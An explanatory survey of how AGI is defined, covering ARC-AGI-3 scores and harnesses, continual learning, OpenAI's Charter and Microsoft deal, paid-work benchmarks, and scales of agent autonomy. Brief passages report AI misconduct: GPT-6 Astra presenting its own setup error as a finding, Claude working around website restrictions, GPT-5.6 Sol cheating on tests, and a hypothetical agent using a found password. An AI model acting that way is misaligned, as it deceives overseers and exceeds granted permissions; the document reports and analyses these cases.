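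Chollet's worry that AI models could gain skill through practice proved justified for the early puzzles. ARC Prize, a foundation he co-founded to run the tests, believes that models had practised on huge numbers of similar puzzles. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model, used the puzzles' standard numbering of colours in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it.

### Games without instructions

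ARC Prize reserves the term AGI for a system that could learn every skill people can learn, and do so "as efficiently as a human can". Its report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a test based on this definition, a set of 135 small games. The games have no instructions, so players have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game appears on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, and the player has a few keys, an undo button and sometimes a click. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and ARC Prize keeps 110 of them private so that developers can't train on them.

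ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public, with ten people attempting each game. A game could enter the test only if at least two of them completed every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders estimate from the official logs that the average tester scored only 48% on the public games.

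The score depends on how many actions a player takes, and time spent thinking doesn't count. For each level, ARC Prize divides the human number of actions by the AI's number and squares the result, with a cap on the credit for using fewer actions than people. If the human figure is 10, an AI that needs 20 actions gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. The human figure is the median among people who completed the level, so on a hard level it covers only the players good enough to finish. Each action is a small piece of experience, so the score is a rough version of the experience term in Chollet's formula.

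| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | standard | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | not stated | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | preserves reasoning | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | not stated | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | not stated | 99.1% |
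| November | GPT-6.2 | not stated | 100% |

The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which also shows many other models remain far behind. Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 81.7% on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but 2.55% on the games. Working out a rule from the examples a puzzle supplies is evidently a different skill from finding examples by exploring.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% in the spring, could often tell what a single action did but not the rule behind it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The next level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on targets. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for the arcade game Breakout.

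### Why the harness mattered

Some of the later improvement came from better memory during the game. OpenAI found that ARC Prize's standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's own harness kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. With these two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text.

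GPT-6 Astra showed an even larger gap. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort in the standard harness and 98.6% in one that preserved its reasoning. (The 99.9% came from a slightly lower effort setting.) With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% in the standard harness but still reached 96.7% in the other.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison for measuring progress between models is 62.7% with 7.8%, but the higher score is still a genuine result for the whole system. The harness gave Astra no hints about the games, and a person who forgot their own reasoning after every move would also play badly.

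Harnesses that people design for particular games deserve more suspicion. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one such harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

In the harness that preserved its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. By the test's measure, it learned more efficiently than people. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Whether a machine learns "as efficiently as a human" therefore depends on whether one counts actions or money.

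Counting actions also measures only a system's experience in the game and omits its priors, the other term in the denominator of Chollet's formula. Astra's training had given it far more knowledge than any human player has. In 2019, Chollet advised against using this kind of test on systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes. ARC Prize tries to address this by making every game unlike existing ones, which reduces but can't eliminate the advantage of prior knowledge.

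*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) compares successful runs by language models with those of 64 people who thought aloud as they played the 25 public games. Both people and models used what they already knew by drawing analogies with familiar games. Models in three of the harnesses recognised between 7% and 11% of the rules before seeing them in action, compared with 4% for people. People more often explored without a particular hypothesis, and half of their successful runs included a rough description of a rule that left out details, compared with 14% of the models' runs. Some of that difference may be due to people speaking their thoughts while the models wrote theirs.

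ARC Prize warned at launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, unlike most problems people face elsewhere. They also test learning within a single game, whereas an employee has to remember what they learned last year.

### Learning that lasts

Continual learning means acquiring and keeping new knowledge and skills after training has ended. There are three main ways for a system built on a language model to learn after training, and they differ in where the new knowledge goes:

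- **The context.** This is the text that the model can take in at one time. If a user pastes in a company's filing rules, the model can follow them immediately, but the knowledge disappears with the conversation unless something saves it.
- **External notes.** The harness stores facts, lessons or instructions in files and retrieves them when they seem relevant. The model itself stays the same.
- **The weights.** These are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Further training on new material changes them, and the model then has the knowledge without having to look it up.

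Changing the weights is the closest to how a brain learns, but new training can overwrite old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that researchers have known about since 1989. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) reports a method that protects the directions in which each table of weights has its strongest effects and confines new learning to the other directions. The method nearly eliminates forgetting in large models.

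*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a model in use is that the model loses its certification. Safety reviews, benchmark reports and outside approvals all apply to one exact set of weights, so they no longer cover the model after an update. Even a perfect method of updating would have this problem, which gives companies a reason to leave the weights unchanged and rely on notes.

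### Does memory have to be inside the model?

Hendrycks and colleagues regard long contexts and retrieval as workarounds that mask a lack of long-term memory. A long context becomes expensive and unwieldy as weeks of material pile up, and looking up a fact is different from learning from an experience. Their test of long-term memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero, covers the ability to "stably acquire, consolidate, and store new information from recent experiences". This includes recalling the gist of a story later and following a user's preferences over time without a reminder. They designed their tests to measure the underlying ability, because a system can often complete a broad task by compensating for a weakness.

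The opposing view is that only behaviour counts. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that continual learning doesn't strictly require changes to a model's weights if the system keeps improving both its stored knowledge and how it manages that knowledge. The older definitions support this view. Legg and Hutter's formula places no limits on an agent's internal workings, and Chollet's covers the whole state of a system, wherever its parts are located.

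The behavioural view is more convincing for a definition of AGI, because a system that improved with experience as people do would be just as useful if it kept its memories in a file. Existing notes may still not be good enough. A system has to know when to consult its notes and how to apply an old entry to a new case, and some skills, such as sensing that a negotiation is about to fail, are hard to write down. Hendrycks and colleagues' argument is strongest as a prediction that systems relying on notes will fall short in practice.

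In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in learning by trial and error, argue that AI trained on human data will struggle to go beyond what humans already know. They think future agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years. One of their examples is a health assistant that tracks a person's sleep and activity for months and adjusts its advice based on measurements such as heart rate. Such an agent would have to keep learning for as long as it was in use, which is much more than any existing test requires.

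### What agents gain from experience

The most direct evidence comes from a November 2026 experiment by Qin, Deng and colleagues, reported in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. They gave five agents sequences of three to five related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting road traffic, with 30 minutes for each problem. In one version, each agent kept its conversation, files and results from problem to problem, and in the other it started afresh every time. The agents' weights stayed the same in both versions.

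All five agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their experience. The experienced versions led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale a quarter of the way through the time limit, but by only 1.2 points at the end. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished clearly ahead, by 7.6 points, while the other four ended within a point of their inexperienced versions. Experience mostly helped agents reach a first working solution quickly, or start from a better one, but it didn't generally make them better at improving a solution after that.

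Qin and colleagues also tested notes on their own by having agents start each forecasting problem afresh, with only a set of summaries that agents had written about earlier work. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, summaries from unrelated problems improved the final results about as much as relevant ones did. Some of the benefit may therefore come from general reminders about good practice rather than from specific knowledge. Most comparisons in the study rest on a single pair of runs, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

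*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), from the CLE Team, uses more realistic work. Each of its 120 tasks has five linked assignments, written by professionals in fields such as finance, healthcare and engineering. In one task, an agent first lists the bug fixes in a newer version of a processor design. It must later use that list to explain a faulty counter, repair the older version and write a notice for customers. An agent that fails an assignment gets some feedback and one more try, and a second failure ends the task. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

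These scores are difficult to interpret, though the CLE Team takes them as a sign of how hard sustained learning is. An agent that learned nothing but had a 76% chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass about 47% of all assignments and complete about 25% of the tasks, which is close to what Opus 5 achieved. Later assignments are meant to be harder, so a steady pass rate could also mean that the agent was learning enough to keep up. Telling these explanations apart would require a comparison with agents that start afresh, like the one Qin and colleagues made.

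Stored lessons can also do harm when an agent applies them too widely. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had agents repair faulty code over 12 rounds, saving useful instructions as they went. Typical scores were around 0.7 to 0.8. Agents that retrieved only the instructions learned from the same type of task scored 0.063 higher on average than agents with one shared memory, and 0.055 higher than agents that never updated their memory. Agents with a shared memory therefore scored slightly lower than those that never updated theirs.

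## Is AGI a matter of doing human jobs?

An employer usually doesn't care whether an assistant keeps what it has learned in its weights or in a file, as long as the work gets done. OpenAI's best-known definition of AGI is also based only on results. The company's Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) explained this as a wish to make machines smarter than people, but the definition doesn't mention knowledge, reasoning or learning.

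OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no condition about work or autonomy. A program that gave brilliant advice on running a hospital but couldn't carry any of it out might satisfy this definition, though it would fail the Charter's.

### Which work, and how much of it?

"Economically valuable work" presumably means work that somebody would pay for. The Charter doesn't limit it to work at a desk, so a literal reading includes nursing, plumbing and picking fruit. Some later definitions are narrower. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) requires only that an AI be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. Mollick points out that this leaves out most jobs, where using a computer is one task among many.

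Machines are still weak at physical work, though they are improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best control program completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the three months to November 2026. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of systems designed specifically for robots.

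"Most" is ambiguous too, because the Charter doesn't say whether to count jobs, tasks or wages. Suppose that a town has 100 workers in three occupations, and an AI outperforms them for part of their working hours:

| Occupation | Workers | Pay per worker | Share of hours in which the AI does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care worker | 50 | $30,000 | 20% |
| Bookkeeper | 30 | $50,000 | 100% |
| Lawyer | 20 | $150,000 | 80% |

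The AI can fully take over only the bookkeepers' jobs, which are 30% of the total. But it outperforms people in 56% of all working hours, equivalent to the hours of 10 care workers, 30 bookkeepers and 16 lawyers. If every hour of a job earns the same pay, those hours account for $4.2 million of the town's $6 million in wages, or 70%. The AI therefore outperforms people at most of the town's work when work is measured in hours or wages, but not when it is measured in whole jobs.

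Economists usually track automation by breaking jobs into tasks, as Ho (2026) explains in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. Their standard tool is O\*NET, a US database of occupations. AI looks more advanced when measured by the tasks it can do than by the jobs it can take over, because it can take over a job only when it can do every task in it.

### Why autonomy is a condition

Morris and colleagues graded autonomy separately from ability, and Hendrycks and colleagues didn't include it among their ten abilities. In a definition based on work, autonomy determines whether a machine does the job or helps a person do it. A translator who has to check every line of an AI's draft may produce twice as much, but the AI hasn't taken over the job.

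The condition also excludes ordinary machinery. Most Americans worked on farms in 1800, and tractors and combine harvesters now far outperform people with hand tools at much of that work. By the standards of 1800, these machines would nearly satisfy the rest of the definition, but most need a driver.

"Highly autonomous" could refer to what a system is able to do alone or to what people allow it to do alone. If the law requires a doctor to sign every prescription, a medical AI that never needs correcting still can't prescribe by itself. The Charter uses the phrase to describe systems, so ability seems the more natural reading. On that reading, a change in the law wouldn't turn an existing system into AGI.

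### How the definition became a contract term

In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. People who define success differently could disagree by years about when the promise applies.

OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft gave both companies a financial stake in the definition of AGI. Microsoft's licences originally covered only technology from before AGI, and OpenAI's board had the power to decide when AGI had arrived. OpenAI could therefore gain from an early declaration, while Microsoft would lose access to the most valuable systems. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had privately agreed the year before that OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about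 $100 billion in profits. A profit figure is easier to check than a claim about most human work, but it doesn't measure how much of that work a system can do.

In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Willison (2026) quotes their joint statement of 27 February 2026, in which they said that the contractual definition and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had met it were unchanged.

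New terms followed on 27 April. According to OpenAI, its payments to Microsoft will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage of revenue and up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products continues through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison took the quoted wording to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. That seems right, since the payments and the licence now run to fixed dates whether or not anyone declares AGI. Both companies had strong financial reasons to define AGI precisely, but they agreed on terms that do not depend on a definition.

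OpenAI also gave AGI less prominence in a new set of principles that April, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports. One principle commits OpenAI to updating its positions as it learns more.

### What tests of real work show

Researchers can test part of the Charter's definition by giving AI systems work that professionals do for pay. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on its own employees' work. APEX-Agents, one of the tests in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, covers professional services. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) concentrate on fields where they expect AI to be most valuable. OpenAI's GDPval compares AI output with professionals' work across a wide range of occupations.

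| Test | Work tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation and data analysis | Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects (2026) |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | research, graphic design and data work | Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% but fully met the standard on no task (November 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting | Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% (2026) |
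| GDPx | 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and finance | the best model scored 12% (early November 2026) |
| GDPval | office and professional tasks from 44 occupations | GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional on about 71% of tasks (December 2025) |

The Remote Labor Index holds AI work to a demanding standard. Human judges compare each piece with what a paid freelancer delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. In one project, a client wanted a new 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier AI attempts, but its crude prongs made it look unprofessional. In another project, a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image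 generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures.

The best score was 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. Some of the rise to 15.8% probably came from the testers' improved setup. They gave each agent a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised its work until it improved or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this criticism helped.

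The testers also tried replacing the human judges with an AI, but it would have accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. Spotting the fake bathroom, for example, required opening the 3D file and inspecting it. The Center for AI Safety considers operating such software one of the agents' weakest skills, though it is improving. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

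Epoch AI's test is closer to hiring someone. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks from the organisation's own work. Each model received about the same background information as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt and no human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

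*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that a task scored at 65% has still failed, because a manager would reject or revise the work. In one experiment, Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was studying to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Anyone relying on its report would have been misled, even if the report met most of the other requirements.

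*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the November round included newer models and that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of general benchmarks. Two Claude models did meet Epoch AI's standard for a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

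The models had no complete successes partly because of how Epoch AI chose the tasks. It had already dropped a basic chart-making task, which its staff now partly automate, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. If researchers remove tasks once AI can do them, the remaining tasks will always make AI look unready. The results are good evidence that these models can't replace Epoch AI's researchers, but they don't show what share of the researchers' work AI can already do.

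The gap between 75.5% on APEX-Agents and 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index is probably due largely to the kind of work tested. Bankers, lawyers and consultants mostly produce documents and spreadsheets, while many of the freelance projects involve video, sound or 3D design. The models also differ in age, so the scores aren't directly comparable. GDPx is difficult because its designers wanted a test that the best models would mostly fail.

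The podcast Justified Posteriors discusses several problems with GDPval. Human experts agreed on which piece of work was better only 70% of the time, so a small lead over professionals may just reflect the graders' taste. Of the AI's losses, 2.7% involved a catastrophic error, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud. A company might reasonably prefer a slightly worse employee who never makes such errors. One of the hosts also argues that much office work consists of coordinating with other people, which a test of finished documents doesn't measure.

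In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reach a similar conclusion about GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index. They expect AI systems that improve on all three to become more useful in practice. But the tasks are clearly specified and fairly self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole profession's work from start to finish. That work also includes finding out what the client wants and noticing when the plan has to change.

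### Does economic value show generality?

A system can make a lot of money without being general. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, and most of its revenue came from advertising. A program that only matched advertisements to readers could therefore pass a test based on profit. It would fail the Charter's definition, which requires a system to outperform people at most work, so this objection applies only to the reported contract term.

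The opposite case is a capable system that people don't use. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) observes that many tasks can't justify the price of Fable 5.2. The law can also prevent people from using a system. 新智元 reports that US export controls interrupted the testing of Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index after 218 of the 240 projects. When the testers lost access, the model's economic value to them fell to zero, but its capabilities didn't change.

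Cost also affects what it means to "outperform" a person. The freelance projects in the index were worth an average of about $600 each, and the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each attempt. If it had spent the full amount every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, which is more than the average project was worth. The real figure is lower because many attempts stayed under the limit, but it doesn't include paying someone to identify the acceptable results.

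The amount of paid human work also changes once AI takes over some of it. Suppose AI bookkeeping becomes almost free in the imaginary town and nobody pays a person to do it any more. If the bookkeepers leave, 70 workers remain, and the AI outperforms them in only 37% of their hours. The AI would have met the definition by hours before it replaced anyone and failed it afterwards, without getting any worse. Fixing the list of work at a particular date would solve this, much as statisticians fix a basket of goods to measure inflation. But the list would become outdated, and a system could master all the work of 2018 without being able to do jobs that appeared later.

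Kan and colleagues' GDPx covers 11 fields rather than the whole economy. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can make good use of the best models, so they leave out government, real estate and insurance. They criticise GDPval and another broad test, Agents' Last Exam, for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from a list of occupations. Their approach makes sense for comparing the newest models, but the broader tests suit the Charter's definition better, because a system could excel in all of GDPx's fields and still be unable to do most work.

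The best argument for defining AGI by work is that most people will notice changes in work. A change in who can earn a living matters to governments and families in a way that a score for working memory doesn't. Work is also observable, because clients already accept or reject it and employers keep records of hours and pay. Tests of work use real tasks, so nobody has to guess how well a score on a mental faculty predicts performance on them. But these tests can't show why a system fails, so a developer who wants to fix the failure would still need something like a cognitive profile.

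## What makes an AI system an agent, and how far does it decide for itself?

Paid work usually takes hours and involves many small decisions. A system that only answers questions can help with a job, but a person still has to choose each step and carry it out. An agent makes at least some of those choices itself. The systems that people call agents vary widely in how many choices they make and which ones.

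### The agent loop

Donta, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI*, divide an agent into parts for perception, cognition, planning, execution and memory. When an agent runs on a language model, these parts work together in a loop:

1. A person sets the goal, usually by typing an instruction.
2. The agent observes its situation. The harness collects information, such as a bug report and a list of files, and gives it to the model as text.
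3. The model plans, often by writing out what it thinks is wrong and what to try next.
4. The model chooses an action and calls a tool to carry it out.
5. The harness returns the result, which might be the contents of a file or an error message.
6. The agent updates its memory. The result joins the record of the work so far, and the harness may also save notes or summarise older material.
7. The agent applies its stopping rule. It goes back to step 2 unless the model has declared the task finished or the agent has reached a limit on time, text or money.

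METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives debugging a complex system as a typical long task. Each repair reveals new problems, which make sense only to someone who knows which repairs they have already tried. An agent that did not update its memory could repeat the same failed repair until it ran out of money.

Lassiter and Bent describe a measure of this problem called the loop rate. It is 1 minus the ratio of different actions or states to total actions. An agent that takes 20 actions, only 8 of them different, has a loop rate of 0.6. But a careful programmer also repeats actions, such as rerunning the same tests after every change. Counting different states is fairer than counting different actions, because the code has changed between test runs.

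### One bug, three ways

Suppose an online shop's checkout page crashes whenever a customer enters a discount code with an empty basket. The page's software divides the discount by the number of items, which causes an error when that number is zero. The same language model could help fix this in three ways.

A programmer could use the model as a chatbot. She pastes in the error message, and it suggests that a division may be failing. She finds the relevant file, pastes that in too, and gets back a corrected line. She then edits the file and runs the shop's tests. If one fails, she decides what to ask next.

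A developer could also build the model into a fixed workflow. Whenever a bug report arrives, an ordinary program sends the model the report and the file named in the error message, prompts it for a correction, and runs the tests. If the tests pass, the program submits the correction for review; otherwise, it forwards the report to a person. The developer set these steps in advance, so the workflow can't search other files if the faulty division is in one of them.

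As an agent, the model receives the report and tools for searching and editing files and running tests. It reproduces the crash, follows the error from the checkout page to a shared file of price calculations, and adds a check for an empty basket. The tests then show that this change has broken the invoice page, which relied on the old behaviour. Although nobody planned for this, the model reads the invoice code, revises its fix and runs the tests again. When all the tests pass, it submits the change and stops.

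| Decision | Chatbot | Fixed workflow | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the goal is | programmer | developer | programmer |
| Which files to read | programmer | developer, in advance | model |
| How to correct the code | model, if the programmer accepts | model | model |
| What to do if a test fails | programmer | developer, in advance | model |
| When to stop | programmer | developer, in advance | model, within the harness's limits |
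| Whether to release the change | programmer | programmer | programmer |

The model has the same knowledge of programming in all three cases. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that one model can have very different properties as an agent, depending on its tools and where people deploy it. A workflow may still be better for routine bugs, because its developer knows in advance what it will do and roughly what it will cost.

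### Where companies and researchers draw the line

Lassiter and Bent quote two companies' definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic describes them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" and keep control over how they accomplish tasks.

A workflow that repaired simple bugs overnight would fit OpenAI's wording but not Anthropic's, because the developer controls the process. An agent that chose every step but needed approval for each one would fit Anthropic's definition more easily than OpenAI's. Anthropic's definition better separates agents from ordinary automation, because OpenAI's wording would also fit a payroll program that accomplishes its task independently every month. However, Anthropic's covers only systems that run on language models, so it excludes most agents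 that researchers built before 2023.

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) make a similar distinction in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, though their definition doesn't mention language models. They call a system agentic if it works towards a goal without following a predefined script. ChatGPT alone doesn't qualify, but a system would if it took a research question and then found the papers, filtered them and summarised the results by itself.

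The disagreement also affects users. Lassiter and Bent describe research by Shome and colleagues (2026) in which people hesitated to give an agent instructions because they couldn't tell how much it would do in response. Shome and colleagues named this "prompt gambling".

### Degrees of agenticness

Lassiter and Bent break agenticness down into five dimensions, and a bug-fixing agent could be weak in any of them:

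| Dimension | Meaning | A bug-fixing agent with this weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | perceiving, understanding and changing its surroundings | can read the code but can't run it |
| Learning and adaptation | improving, and adjusting to new conditions | keeps trying a correction that has already failed |
| Autonomy | working without outside guidance | asks the programmer which file to open |
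| Goal-directed behaviour | forming, understanding and achieving objectives | tidies the page layout and leaves the crash |
| Temporal coherence | keeping its memory, context and intent consistent over time | undoes its own repair two hours later |

Lassiter and Bent collected dozens of ways to measure these properties, and some need more work. One proposed index of temporal coherence measures how far a system's internal state has moved when it receives the same test input at two different times. The formula gives a higher score for more movement, but the accompanying explanation treats a low score as a sign of drift, so either the formula or the explanation must be reversed.

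Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compared seven definitions from computer science and settled on four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. Two of these are autonomy, the capacity to act without outside direction or control, and efficacy, the ability to perceive and affect an environment. Efficacy depends on the agent's power over events and how much the environment matters. A system with limited powers rates 1 in a simulation and 3 in the physical world, while one that could thoroughly reshape the physical world would rate 5. An AI that executes trades therefore has more efficacy than one that only recommends them.

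Goal complexity rises from a single, direct goal at level 1 to many difficult subgoals that the agent must balance and put in order at level 4. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast switching off a light with choosing the right interest rate for a national economy. Generality runs from one speciality, such as a single game, to every cognitive task people do.

They rated several older systems, including the 2022 version of ChatGPT and a Waymo self-driving car:

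| Dimension | ChatGPT-3.5 | Waymo car |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2: answers alone, but people start its tasks and check its work | 4: drives alone, with remote help in unusual cases |
| Efficacy | 2: affects the world only through the people who read its answers | 4: moves passengers through real traffic |
| Goal complexity | 3: handles complicated requests, but can't always break them into subtasks | 4: balances route, safety, speed and comfort |
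| Generality | 3: does several different kinds of language task | 2: does only driving and navigation |

The car acts more independently and its mistakes matter more, but the chatbot can do a wider range of things. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with tools such as browser control. It scored one level higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on everything except generality, where they were equal.

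Efficacy is the hardest of the four dimensions to apply to current agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones that the AI can influence only through people. A coding agent that changes a shop's live website doesn't fit any of these categories well, because it acts without a human intermediary and doesn't handle physical objects. Lassiter and Bent also point out that the levels of generality depend on how many tasks an agent has mastered but include no criterion for mastery.

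Flehmig and colleagues use a third list: autonomy, goal complexity, environmental complexity and adaptability. All three lists include autonomy and some measure of goals, but the case for making generality part of the definition of an agent is weaker. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that some of the definitions they compared don't mention it explicitly. They also give AlphaGo, which can only play Go, the same autonomy rating as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

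### Scales of autonomy

Morris and colleagues' scale of autonomy describes the role an AI plays alongside a person. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their scale of autonomy from the car industry's levels of driving automation.

| Level | Morris and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no AI | acts only as a person dictates |
| 1 | tool: a person controls the task and automates minor parts of it | does one task automatically, with direct oversight of everything else |
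| 2 | consultant: takes a substantial role, but only when a person asks | does a range of tasks while a person stays ready to take over |
| 3 | collaborator: shares the work and the setting of goals equally | does most tasks alone, but needs a person's input on critical decisions |
| 4 | expert: leads the work while a person guides it or does subtasks | does everything alone in certain circumstances, with human oversight outside them |
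| 5 | agent: fully autonomous | does everything without oversight or control |

The same number can mean different things on the two scales. The bug-fixing agent is at level 4 on Morris and colleagues' scale because it leads the work, but it is only at level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's if it has to ask the programmer before changing how discounts work. Lassiter and Bent note that most systems people call agents fall short of the level Morris and colleagues named "agent". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't consider level 5 a desirable goal unless a system has limited capabilities, robustly shares its users' aims and can't affect anything outside a contained environment.

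Another scale, by Feng and colleagues (2025), describes the user's role instead. Lassiter and Bent explain that the user moves from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer, who can read the agent's logs but can't intervene. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose a system's autonomy independently of its capability. For example, they could require a highly capable agent to ask before every step, or let a weak one run all night without asking.

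### Able, allowed, or neither asked nor allowed

The phrase "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's Charter could refer to what a system can do alone or to what people allow it to do, and "autonomy" can also mean acting without permission. The shop's agent may be able to install its correction on the live website without help, even if the shop only allows it to propose changes. If the agent finds an employee's password in a settings file and uses it to install the correction, it is acting without permission.

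Developers can make an agent better able to work alone by improving its skill and reliability. A shop can grant or withdraw permission in an afternoon by changing the agent's tools and passwords. Whether the agent acts without permission depends on how it behaves when it meets a limit, which skill scores don't measure.

AI agents sometimes act without permission. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task forbids.

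Measures of autonomy can easily mix up these meanings. Lassiter and Bent list one such measure, the human intervention rate, which is how often a supervisor steps in. A low rate might mean that the agent is competent, that it has little power to cause trouble, or that nobody was watching.

### Choosing means and choosing ends

The definitions that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compared also differ on whose goals an agent pursues. Franklin and Graesser wrote in 1997 that an autonomous agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", while Wooldridge wrote in 1999 that agents act to meet their "design objectives".

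Current agents are much closer to Wooldridge's description. The programmer wants the checkout page to work, and the agent decides which files to read and what to change. It sets subgoals, such as reproducing the crash, and drops them when they are no longer needed. Flehmig and colleagues limit their analysis to systems that pursue human-defined goals under human supervision, which is also how companies normally use agents.

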